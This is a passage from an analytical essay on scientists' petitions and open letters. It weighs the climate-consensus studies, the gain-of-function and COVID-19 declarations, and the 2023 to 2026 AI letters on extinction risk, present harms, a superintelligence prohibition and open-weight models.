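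*Expert Credibility in Climate Change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010) compared the publication records of 1,372 researchers who had taken a public position on climate change. Those classed as unconvinced had signed statements disputing that humans were causing most of the warming. Those classed as convinced had signed one of four statements calling for action on climate, or had helped write the physical-science volume of the IPCC's 2007 report. To count as a climate researcher, a person needed at least 20 climate publications. This rule removed about 80% of the unconvinced, as Scientific American reported, and fewer than 10% of the convinced. The remaining convinced researchers had published an average of 119 climate papers, compared with 60 for the remaining unconvinced. Only one of the 50 most prolific researchers was unconvinced, and about 97% of the leading researchers were convinced.

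Some critics objected that the study counted the IPCC's authors as convinced, though they had never said they were. Anderegg and colleagues conceded that this was an assumption, but found similar results when they included only people who had signed a statement. Other critics thought two groups were too crude for such a complicated subject, but only three of the 1,372 people were in both groups, and two of those had signed a statement by mistake.

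The objection to counting papers is harder to dismiss. Sceptics argued that journals suppressed their work, and pointed to stolen emails in which climate scientists had vowed to keep certain papers out of the IPCC's report. Stephen Schneider, a co-author of the study, called this "a data-free assertion of conspiracy", and the report did include the papers. Education is a better test because degrees don't depend on journals' decisions. In a sample of the unconvinced, 30% had no documented PhD in a natural science, compared with an estimated 5% of researchers who published on climate. Paper counts also favour older scientists and those with large teams, and a scientist who publishes a lot can still be wrong.

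The study also left out everyone who had kept quiet. Anderegg and colleagues relied on surveys for those people, including one by Doran and Zimmerman (2009) with 3,146 respondents. It found that 97% of those who actively published on climate thought human activity was a significant cause of warming, though that group had fewer than 80 people. The surveys and the signature study have different weaknesses but reached nearly the same number, and that agreement is much better evidence than any of the petitions offered.

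### Making viruses more dangerous, 2014 to 2017

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. Experiments that give a microbe new abilities are called gain-of-function research. Supporters hoped to learn which natural mutations to watch for, while critics feared that an accident could start a pandemic.

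A series of accidents revived the dispute in the summer of 2014. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention admitted mishandling anthrax and H5N1, and staff at a Food and Drug Administration facility found forgotten smallpox samples. On 14 July, 18 researchers calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group (2014) published a statement. They wrote that incidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week in American laboratories, and that new strains of influenza, once established in people, had historically infected at least a quarter of the world's population within two years. The group wanted scientists to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits and a comparison with safer methods. They suggested starting with a modern version of the 1975 Asilomar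 meeting.

The day before the statement appeared, the NIH dropped 11 members of its biosecurity advisory board, according to the blog Avian Flu Diary (2014). Several former members of that board were among the signers.

Two weeks later 36 scientists replied under the name Scientists for Science. One organiser, the microbiologist Paul Duprex, acknowledged that the Cambridge statement was one of the things that had prompted them to act, according to *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Fouchier and Kawaoka both signed. The group was confident that researchers could do such work safely, and said that strict rules already covered it, which had not been the case for recombinant DNA research before Asilomar. They also preferred to put effort into running laboratories well rather than limiting the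 types of experiment.

They disagreed mainly about what to do about an uncertain risk. The Cambridge group wanted the risk-benefit analysis finished before the experiments continued. Scientists for Science warned that the results of research are often unanticipated and build up over time, so risk-benefit analyses are "difficult to assess accurately". If they were right, a halt until the analysis was done could last indefinitely, but the same difficulty gave them less reason to be confident that the work was worth the risk. Many of the Cambridge signers worked in epidemiology, public health or biosecurity, while Scientists for Science drew heavily on virologists, some of whom would lose funding under a halt. These backgrounds can help readers look for bias on each side, but they do not affect the chance of a laboratory leak.

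On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a pause in new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The NIH initially identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause.

The Cambridge statement easily passes two of the four tests of influence. It preceded the decision by three months, and its request to stop until a risk assessment is complete closely matches the policy. It does less well on citation. In its published answers to common questions, the U.S. Government (2014) attributed the pause to that year's accidents in federal laboratories and mentioned neither group. *White House to Cut Funding for Risky Biological Study* (McNeil, 2014), a news report from the time, named both the accidents and the controversy as causes.

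The accidents explain the timing of the halt well, but they explain its target less well, because none of the publicised incidents came from a gain-of-function experiment. Based on the accidents alone, officials might have ordered better handling of anthrax and an inventory of old freezers. They needed a further argument to justify a halt in modifying flu viruses, and the Cambridge group had published one. But the argument was older than the group's statement. Flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had observed a voluntary moratorium on this kind of work in 2012 because of public alarm. At most, one can reasonably credit the Cambridge group with connecting the accidents to a remedy when officials needed one.

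Scientists for Science also got some of what it wanted. It had asked for a meeting under a neutral host such as the National Academy of Sciences, and the government arranged two symposia through the National Academies' research council. The pause, which officials had expected to last a year, lasted more than three. It ended on 19 December 2017, when the government adopted a new review system, set out in NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Under this system, a multidisciplinary panel at the health department had to review any proposal likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen before the NIH could fund it. According to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, experts welcomed the change, though some still wanted to know how laboratories should publish dangerous results. Case-by-case review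 fell between the two groups' positions, and it seems to have made no difference that one side started with twice as many signers.

### COVID-19, 2020

In early October 2020, professors Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard met at the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, and wrote a declaration against lockdowns. They proposed "focused protection", under which governments would shield old and vulnerable people while those at low risk resumed normal life and built up immunity through infection. No vaccine was yet available to the public.

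Within two weeks opponents published the John Snow Memorandum in *The Lancet*. They called the plan "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". They argued that uncontrolled spread among the young would reach the vulnerable anyway, and that nobody had shown that immunity after infection would last. They wanted governments to keep suppressing the virus. The two sides disagreed about facts, such as how long immunity lasts and whether shielding could work, and about how to weigh deaths from the virus against the harm done by closing schools and businesses.

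By April 2021 the Great Barrington website listed 764,172 "concerned citizens", 41,895 medical practitioners and 13,796 medical and public health scientists. The Snow website had 3,600 names. Great Barrington's larger count of scientists is hard to verify, because its organisers gave names and affiliations for only 443 of them. In the declaration's first week, Sky News had also found an apparently fake name, "Dr Johnny Bananas", among the listed experts.

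In *Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow* (2022), John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist known for his work on unreliable research, tested the view that Great Barrington was a minority position among experts. He compared the 47 original signers of the Great Barrington Declaration with the 34 of the John Snow Memorandum. He checked which signers were among the most-cited 2% of authors in their field, or the top 100,000 across all of science, and counted their Twitter followers.

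| Measure | Great Barrington | John Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Original signers | 47 | 34 |
| Among the most-cited authors | 21 (45%) | 15 (44%) |
| Most-cited authors in a random 30 from the longer lists | 5 | 3 |
| Had a personal Twitter account, April 2021 | 19 | 34 |
| Median Twitter followers, April 2021 | 0 | 31,600 |
| More than 50,000 followers, April 2021 | 3 | 10 |

The two groups were equally eminent by this measure, but the Snow signers had a far larger audience. Ioannidis concluded that their "Twitter firepower" may have created the impression that most knowledgeable scientists agreed with them, and that the citation data clearly contradicted this impression. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) promoted the study as a vindication.

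But the data can't support that conclusion. In *The epidemiologists and the Kardashians* (2022), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, the statistician Andrew Gelman explained that finding out whether a view is in the minority among experts requires measuring what experts think, but Ioannidis had measured how expert the signers were. His database covered about eight million authors, so the top 2% would be around 160,000 people, of whom 36 appear among the original signers of the two texts. Ioannidis acknowledged that the vast majority of the most influential scientists had signed neither.

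His measure of eminence also didn't account for whether a signer's field was relevant. The highly cited Great Barrington signers included a philosopher, a climate geographer and a biophysicist, and 17 fields appeared only on that side. Ioannidis saw this as useful diversity, since lockdowns affect much more than infections. A critic could say that being highly cited in philosophy doesn't qualify someone to judge whether a government can shield the elderly from a virus. Both have a point, because the dispute was about both virology and social costs, but a citation total doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of knowledge.

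Most of the anger concerned the "Kardashian index", which Ioannidis used to compare the signers' fame with their research. The geneticist Neil Hall proposed it in 2014 and later said it was satire. It divides a scientist's Twitter followers by the number expected from their citations, which Hall estimated as 43.3 × C^0.32, where C is total citations. David Gorski, a surgeon and a fierce critic of the declaration, objected that any young scientist with a modest following will score highly because they have had little time to collect citations. The published scores are also wrong, because they fit the formula only if C is each person's H-index, a much smaller number (someone with an H-index of 30 has 30 papers with at least 30 citations each). The highest score, 2,569 for the Great Barrington signer Karol Sikora, should be about 520 based on total citations. The error does not affect the follower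 counts, which are Ioannidis's better evidence.

Politicians cared less about which petition had more signatures. Gorski writes that the declaration's authors had easy access to Donald Trump's administration, Boris Johnson's government in Britain and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and that Trump's and Johnson's policies essentially aligned with the declaration. But the order of events suggests the declaration was less influential than that. Gupta had briefed Johnson in September 2020, and Bhattacharya and Kulldorff had appeared with DeSantis the same month, a day before he lifted Florida's limits on restaurants. The three authors met Trump's health secretary, Alex Azar, the day after they signed the declaration. These politicians had mostly sought out the scientists before the declaration was written. And a month after it was signed, Johnson put England into a second lockdown, which its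 authors opposed.

Signers on both sides later ran federal agencies. Joe Biden made Rochelle Walensky, one of the original Snow signers, director of the CDC in 2021. After Trump returned to office, the Senate confirmed Bhattacharya as director of the NIH in March 2025. Francis Collins, who led the NIH in 2020, had called him and his co-authors "fringe epidemiologists" in an email days after the declaration. Kulldorff lost his post at Harvard, joined the government's vaccine advisory committee in June 2025, became its chair, and moved to a job in the health department that December. Gupta stayed at Oxford. Both appointments to run agencies followed a change of president, and neither shows that the appointee's side had won the scientific argument.

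Later evidence settled parts of the argument. The Omicron variant reinfected large numbers of people, which was strong evidence against the hope that infection would give the whole population lasting protection. Research on lost schooling supported the Great Barrington Declaration's warnings about the harm from school closures.

### How a long list makes a lopsided field look even

The number of names on a petition depends on how many people hold the view and what share of them sign. Suppose 97% of 10,000 specialists agree on something. If half of the 300 dissenters sign a petition, it will have 150 names. The other 9,700 may see no need for a petition, and if 2% of them sign a reply, it will have 194. A newspaper that prints both totals will make the field look almost evenly divided when it is split 97 to 3.

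Opening the list to non-specialists makes this worse, because the pool of possible signers grows much faster than the pool of people who know the subject. Robinson drew on millions of graduates and could easily outnumber all climate scientists. Sometimes the organisers' list is also wrong. The psychology paper *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports that many of the 105 signers of the 1995 Leipzig Declaration, another text against the climate consensus, worked in unrelated fields, and that 12 denied having signed.

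The public underestimated scientists' agreement on climate change. In a 2013 survey described in *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, only 42% of American adults believed that most scientists thought global warming was happening, and 22% put the level of agreement above 80%. Petitions can't fully explain this, since people also hear from politicians and lobbyists. But in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested the effect of the Oregon Petition, whose signers were mostly non-specialists, on about 2,000 Americans. People who read the accurate statement that 97% of climate scientists agreed raised their estimates of the consensus by about 20 percentage points. Those who saw the petition lowered theirs by about 9. People who saw both ended up roughly where they had started.

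News coverage can have the same effect. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, a 2019 study, compared 386 prominent climate contrarians with 386 highly cited climate scientists. Only 224 of the contrarians had any publications in the study's database. Together they had produced 3,367 articles, compared with 12,665 by the 224 most-cited scientists. Yet the two full groups appeared about equally often in mainstream news outlets. Part of the publication gap comes from the study's design, because the researchers chose the scientists for their citations. They also counted only work on climate change, so a distinguished meteorologist could have no publications counted, as they acknowledged in an *Addendum*. The equal coverage is more telling than the publication gap, because readers couldn't tell from it how the field was divided.

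A list of names is much more reliable as evidence that dissent exists. After July 2014 nobody could plausibly claim that all microbiologists were happy with gain-of-function research, and the Great Barrington Declaration showed that some well-qualified epidemiologists opposed lockdowns. If the organisers publish the names, readers can also look up who the dissenters are, what they have studied and what they stand to lose.

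Two days before the Great Barrington Declaration, Ioannidis (2020) argued in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era* that petitions are good for advocacy but bad for deciding scientific questions. He cited his own survey of scientists who had signed a call to abandon "statistical significance", a common threshold for research findings. Several had not read the text before publication, many disagreed with some of its points, and most had recently used the methods it condemned. He also warned that junior researchers may feel unable to refuse when a senior colleague asks them to sign.

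Majorities can overstate their case as well. The Snow signers titled their letter in *The Lancet* "Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic", although 34 authors can't establish a consensus any more than 47 can refute one. Climate scientists had surveys and decades of published research to support their claim of consensus. In October 2020 the pandemic was less than a year old, and the Snow signers asked readers to take the consensus largely on trust.

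## Do the letters disagree about which harms matter?

The people who signed letters about AI in 2023 disagreed about what the danger was. Between March and July, five groups published texts that named different harms and held different people responsible for them. The scientists who argued over gain-of-function research, by contrast, all had the same danger in mind, a pandemic that starts in a laboratory.

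| Text | Harm | Comparison | Who causes it | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 22 March | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement by "nonhuman minds", loss of control of civilisation | Human cloning, germline modification, gain-of-function research, eugenics | AI labs in an "out-of-control race" | Stop training systems above GPT-4 for at least six months |
| "Stochastic Parrots" reply, 31 March | Exploited workers, data theft, synthetic media, concentrated power | None | People and corporations that build and deploy AI for profit | Rules on transparency, accountability and labour practices |
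| AAAI presidents' letter, April | Errors, bias, loss of privacy, misuse, effects on jobs | None; cites useful AI, such as cancer screening | "Bad actors" for misuse, otherwise nobody | Wide collaboration, research funding, access to company models |
| Extinction statement, 30 May | Extinction | Pandemics and nuclear war | Nobody | Make the risk a global priority |
| BCS letter, July | None; denies an existential threat | None | Nobody | Professional standards, a code of conduct, well-funded regulation |

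### The five texts of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asks four questions. Two are about propaganda and the loss of jobs. The other two are whether to build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter, and "existential" appears only in the titles of works it cites. The BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* nevertheless reported that the letter had called superintelligent AI an "existential risk". Coverage like this made the letter seem narrower than it was.

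But its main request concerned only future systems. The Future of Life Institute explained that a pause would not stop anyone from using AI already on the market. Those existing systems were doing the damage that critics cared about most. The proposals that could have reduced that damage, such as liability for harm and new regulators, came near the end of the letter and got much less attention.

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied on 31 March. Their 2021 paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", described the biases and environmental impact of large language models. Gebru and Mitchell had lost their jobs at Google after a dispute over it. Gebru then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which hosted the reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. In it, the four wrote that AI's harms "follow from the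 acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

The reply addressed blame as much as harm. The pause letter had referred to disruptions "that AI will cause", as though the technology acted by itself. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the four as answering that the race to build larger models is "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". The four did support some of the letter's proposals. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, these included watermarks to help people tell real from synthetic media, an idea the four had suggested in 2021.

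In April, nineteen past, present and incoming presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, offered what they called "a balanced perspective". They began with AI's uses in cancer screening, mail sorting and protein research. Then they listed its faults, adding that researchers were "hard at work" on them and that AI itself could sometimes help. They mentioned neither extinction nor a pause. They asked governments to pay for research on large models, and companies to give university researchers access to theirs. Most of the signers were academics, so these measures would have benefited their own colleagues.

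The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement followed at the end of May. It compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not say how extinction might happen or who would be responsible. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could therefore sign it without accusing themselves. They could hardly have signed the "Stochastic Parrots" reply, which describes much smaller harms but blames the companies that deploy AI for them.

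Eight days later BCS, formerly the British Computer Society, began inviting signatures for a rebuttal. By the time it published the letter in July, more than 1,300 people had signed, including the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, according to UKTN's *AI won't be 'evil robot overlords', says BCS chief* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the signers wanted to "counter 'A.I. doom'". The letter, *The future of AI*, opens with the flat claim that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity". The signers predicted that AI would be a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right", but did not explain why wrong decisions could never be catastrophic. BCS's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, told journalists that the letter showed what Britain's technology community believed, but a list of people who chose to sign can't show what the whole community believed.

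### Did the pause letter misuse its sources?

The pause letter opens with the claim that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks" and cites 12 works in support. These include the "Stochastic Parrots" paper and a 2022 paper co-written by Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut. Dori-Hacohen, Bender, Gebru and Mitchell all publicly objected within days.

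Max Tegmark, the institute's president, whose own book was also among the 12, defended the citations. He told Reuters that citing people "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. That standard is reasonable, but two of the citations don't meet it. "Stochastic Parrots" had warned against crediting language models with understanding, so it hardly endorses the phrase "human-competitive intelligence". Dori-Hacohen had argued that the AI of the time could already affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. Both papers support the claim that AI poses serious risks, but not the disputed claim that the risks come from AI that rivals human intelligence.

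The complaint was therefore justified, though it doesn't show that a pause was a bad idea. Other cited researchers were content, including Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. He stood by the letter and argued that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* makes a related criticism. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who write the blog, agreed that misinformation, effects on work and safety were all real risks, "but not in the way the letter implies". So two people could both worry about misinformation and still have different problems in mind.

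Dori-Hacohen later signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence extinction statement, which was consistent with her earlier paper on existential risk. In the paper she had objected to the idea that only very intelligent machines could add to that risk, and the statement left that question open.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the extinction statement argued that it drew attention away from people AI was already hurting. Alex Hanna of DAIR and Emily Bender made this case in Scientific American, citing wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They wrote that harms like these are the real threat, and dismissed AI's power to destroy humanity as "imagined".

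The argument depends on attention being scarce. A legislature can pass only so many laws in a session, and a foundation that pays for research on runaway AI can't spend the same money on studying wrongful arrests. If most experts who appear in the news talk about extinction, officials may put off the other problems.

Critics added that this suits the companies. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes several ways it might. Warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power, which helps to attract investors and staff. Executives can appear responsible by calling for rules on hypothetical future systems, while avoiding rules on privacy, copyright and pay that would cost them money now. If the rules do come, large firms can afford to comply, but small rivals may not be able to. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* therefore urged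 the government to set the agenda instead of leaving it to the industry, starting with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022.

These motives are plausible, but a claim that is convenient for a company can still be true. Many signers of the extinction statement were academics with no AI product to sell.

Hendrycks denied that people had to choose between addressing AI's present harms and reducing the risk of extinction. On the day he released the extinction statement, he listed bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among AI's urgent risks, and NPR (2023) quoted him as saying that managing several risks at once is "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'". He thought it would be equally reckless to attend only to present harms or to ignore them.

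The philosopher Huw Price, another signer of the statement, went further in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that compared talk of AI doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand. Price argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggested commercial aviation, with about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a rough standard. Setting the extinction risk aside therefore requires extreme confidence that it is tiny, and much stronger evidence than taking it seriously does. Price doubted that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise for such confidence.

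One objection is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a big enough catastrophe. Price conceded this in general but thought it irrelevant here, since AI researchers were giving probabilities that were far from tiny. His argument shows that some people should work on extinction risk, but not how many, or how much of a regulator's time they should get. Hanna and Bender could accept his principle and still think the balance was wrong. Price admitted that money and time are limited, and thought this was a reason for the same people to study both kinds of risk.

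Researchers can test whether extinction warnings distract the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance. They assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as an existential threat, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

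Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. If extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms, those who read the warnings should have rated these harms lower than the group that read nothing did.

| Effect of reading existential-risk headlines | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
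| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2), borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2), not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. The only result that fits the distraction argument is from Study 2, where the rated impact of immediate harms fell. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so they corrected for the likelihood that a few results would look significant by chance. After that correction, the drop narrowly missed significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms as likelier than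 existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes ordinary readers forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the critics' main concern. Respondents can rate two dangers as serious, but a minister with one slot in the legislative calendar has to choose between them. The participants read five headlines once, while officials heard about extinction for months from people they respected. Nobody in the experiments was allocating grants or drafting laws. Hoes was rightly cautious in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems.

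Warnings about extinction may not even be very effective at getting the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on them have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to grasp exponential growth. They found that people were more concerned when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. If this is right, Hanna and Bender have less reason to worry about competing for the public's attention than for that of officials and donors.

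### Are AI safety and AI ethics two communities?

Journalists often described the dispute as one between AI safety researchers, who worry about losing control of advanced systems, and AI ethics researchers, who study bias, labour and accountability. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) checked whether the two groups work together. They used lists of keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45% of these matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords and fewer than 10% both.

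Roytburg and Miller then traced who had written papers with whom, and report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Only 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the data, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 90.7%.

The 83.1% figure shows a real separation, because random pairing between the two groups would give roughly 50%. But it exaggerates how divided the whole field is. Roytburg and Miller also report figures of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. These three percentages are consistent if the calculation counts only authors who work purely on safety or purely on ethics. That would exclude authors who work on both, and 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had matched keywords from both fields.

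A single ethics keyword in a long list of safety papers was enough to classify an author as "mixed", so the 51% may include many people who work almost entirely in one field. The study also leaves out preprints and most policy work. The safest conclusion is that there are two recognisable clusters with a large, loosely defined group between them.

The letters don't fit two camps either. BCS's signers agreed with Bender and Gebru in rejecting the existential threat, but they called AI a "force for good", which was close to the industry promotion that Bender and Gebru were attacking. The AAAI presidents discussed bias and privacy, as ethics researchers do, but didn't blame any company. Bristow and colleagues list other groups that fit neither camp, including security professionals, open-source developers, people in poorer countries and those who want to speed AI up. They also point out that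 safety and ethics researchers share several beliefs, including that competition makes companies careless and that governments should regulate them.

Some people signed more than one of the 2023 letters. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia signed both the AAAI letter and the extinction statement. Bart Selman of Cornell signed those two and, according to the Future of Life Institute's published list, the pause letter. He evidently saw no contradiction between the AAAI letter's balanced account of AI's benefits and the extinction statement's warning that AI might cause human extinction.

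### Facts, values and expertise

The factual dispute is mainly about whether people will build AI that they can't control. Bristow and colleagues call this "arguably one of the root differences". Safety researchers generally think such systems will eventually be possible, while their critics in AI ethics regard the chance as negligible for the foreseeable future. Much else in the dispute follows from this, because a person who thinks the risk is negligible will see money spent on it as wasted and will look for a hidden motive in anyone who keeps raising it.

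The two sides also have different values. Bristow and colleagues describe safety researchers as mostly utilitarian, meaning they try to do the most good for the greatest number, including future generations. Ethics researchers tend to prioritize those who are worst off now. Mitchell had this in mind when she told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". In their reply to the pause letter, she and her co-authors traced its priorities to longtermism, the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive today.

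This difference in values probably explains less of the disagreement than either side suggests. If AI might kill everyone within a few decades, it would kill the poor and marginalised too, so people who put them first have reason to worry. People also don't need to care about the distant future to want to avoid dying in the next few decades. Values matter more when the risk is remote or very small, because then the lives at stake are mostly those of people not yet born. Many critics would therefore change their position if they changed their minds about the facts, whatever their values. A change in values alone is less likely to move them, since even a committed longtermist has no reason to work on a danger that doesn't exist.

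Disagreement about who counts as an expert is harder to settle. The Center for AI Safety sorts its signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", a group that includes philosophers, two former heads of government or state and the musician Grimes. BCS relied on working technologists, and the AAAI letter on people their colleagues had elected. Many in AI ethics would also give weight to sociologists and to people who have lost a job or a benefit because of an algorithm. According to Bristow and colleagues, many in that field see safety researchers as a narrow group, largely white men from elite universities, who overlook harms they will never suffer. Safety researchers complain that their critics use insults instead of arguments, for example by calling language models "spicy autocorrect".

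Price compares the AI researchers who warn of extinction with the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Managers overruled the engineers, and seven astronauts died. The comparison supports listening to experts whose warnings are unwelcome, but Price admits it is imperfect. The *Challenger* engineers had worked on the part that failed and had a specific reason to expect failure in cold weather. The AI researchers were warning about machines no one had yet built. Knowing how to train a model helps in judging whether a much stronger one could escape control, but so does knowing how institutions, markets and armies behave, which few of the researchers had studied.

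### The divide by 2026

Some people tried early on to bring the two sides together. VentureBeat reported that in 2023 Alondra Nelson, who had recently left the White House, shared a statement on AI harms whose signers included Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind. Nelson also cited a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study, which held that present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserve urgent attention.

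The Future of Life Institute changed its framing too. In October 2023 it joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in a letter with a subtitle about addressing "both present harms and emerging threats". Its summary of the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 warns of companies replacing people in ever more roles and "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions". The "Stochastic Parrots" statement had made concentrated power central to its case in 2023. The institute may have been persuaded, or it may have noticed that unions and faith groups would more readily sign a text about work and power than one about digital minds.

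Bender's position has changed little. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "AI" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies that exist or are near. If she is right, a warning about "AI" as a single force makes little sense. But the technology has advanced a great deal since she and her co-authors dismissed "human-competitive intelligence" as hype, and that part of their reply is much less convincing now. Their points about labour, data and corporate power don't depend on how capable the models are.

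Alliances have also shifted. Thomas Dietterich signed the AAAI presidents' mild letter in 2023, then signed the Center for AI Safety's statement against Anthropic in November 2026. Three years earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the Center's public statement that AI might cause human extinction. He and the Center later fell out over whether his company was making extinction more likely.

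## Do the letters disagree about what should be done?

People who agree about a danger can still want different remedies. Between October 2025 and October 2026, experts and companies signed statements asking governments to prohibit superintelligence, avoid restricting open-weight models, prepare ways to slow AI down, and create an international safety body. Some of these requests conflict, but fewer than you would expect from the public arguments about them.

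### A prohibition on superintelligence

The one-sentence superintelligence statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. In a short preamble, the Future of Life Institute gave its reasons: many leading AI companies say they want to build superintelligence in the coming decade, and critics fear consequences ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to human extinction. In its press release, the institute complained that the companies were going ahead without "guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent". It did not object to AI tools, which it thought could bring great benefits to health and prosperity.

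The prohibition would reverse the burden of proof. At present a company may generally build a more capable model unless a government finds a reason to stop it. Under the statement, developers would have to convince scientists and the public first. Drug companies work under a similar rule, but they can run trials on a few hundred volunteers and stop if something goes wrong. If the signers are right about the danger, the harm from a failed trial of superintelligence could be irreversible, so scientists would have to base their consensus on theory and experiments on weaker systems.

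That consensus might never come. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes experts as divided between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and those who see a chance above 90%. With opinions that far apart, a conditional prohibition could easily last for decades. Many signers would accept this because they think nobody should build something so dangerous while experts disagree that much. But for anyone who wants superintelligence eventually, it matters that the statement has no deadline and names nobody to decide when its conditions have been met.

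Supporters described the statement in different ways. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety called it a "Superintelligence Moratorium". According to The Decoder, Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that no reasonable version of the policy would substantially slow AI development for the next few years. He saw the statement as a way to establish that people oppose superintelligence, a purpose that doesn't require a detailed policy.

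His reading quickly became outdated. By July 2026, employees of the leading companies were warning that AI might soon automate AI research. If that could lead to superintelligence in a short time, a prohibition would have to cover work already under way.

Dean Ball also has a point when he complains that a workable version of the statement would be unpleasant to sign. To enforce a prohibition, governments would need to find secret projects in other countries, and inspectors could leak commercial or military secrets. Officials could abuse their enforcement powers, and people would lose any benefits the forbidden systems might have brought. The signers can reasonably think a prohibition is worth these drawbacks, but they didn't have to say so to sign the statement.

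### The case for open weights

Microsoft's letter of 24 July 2026 followed the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that came close to the best American models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the campaign to the shock of its release. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. As Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune, the signers didn't mention China or Moonshot. They appealed to American competitiveness instead.

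Part of the argument is economic. Microsoft and its co-signers wrote that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single supplier. More companies can compete, which lowers prices.

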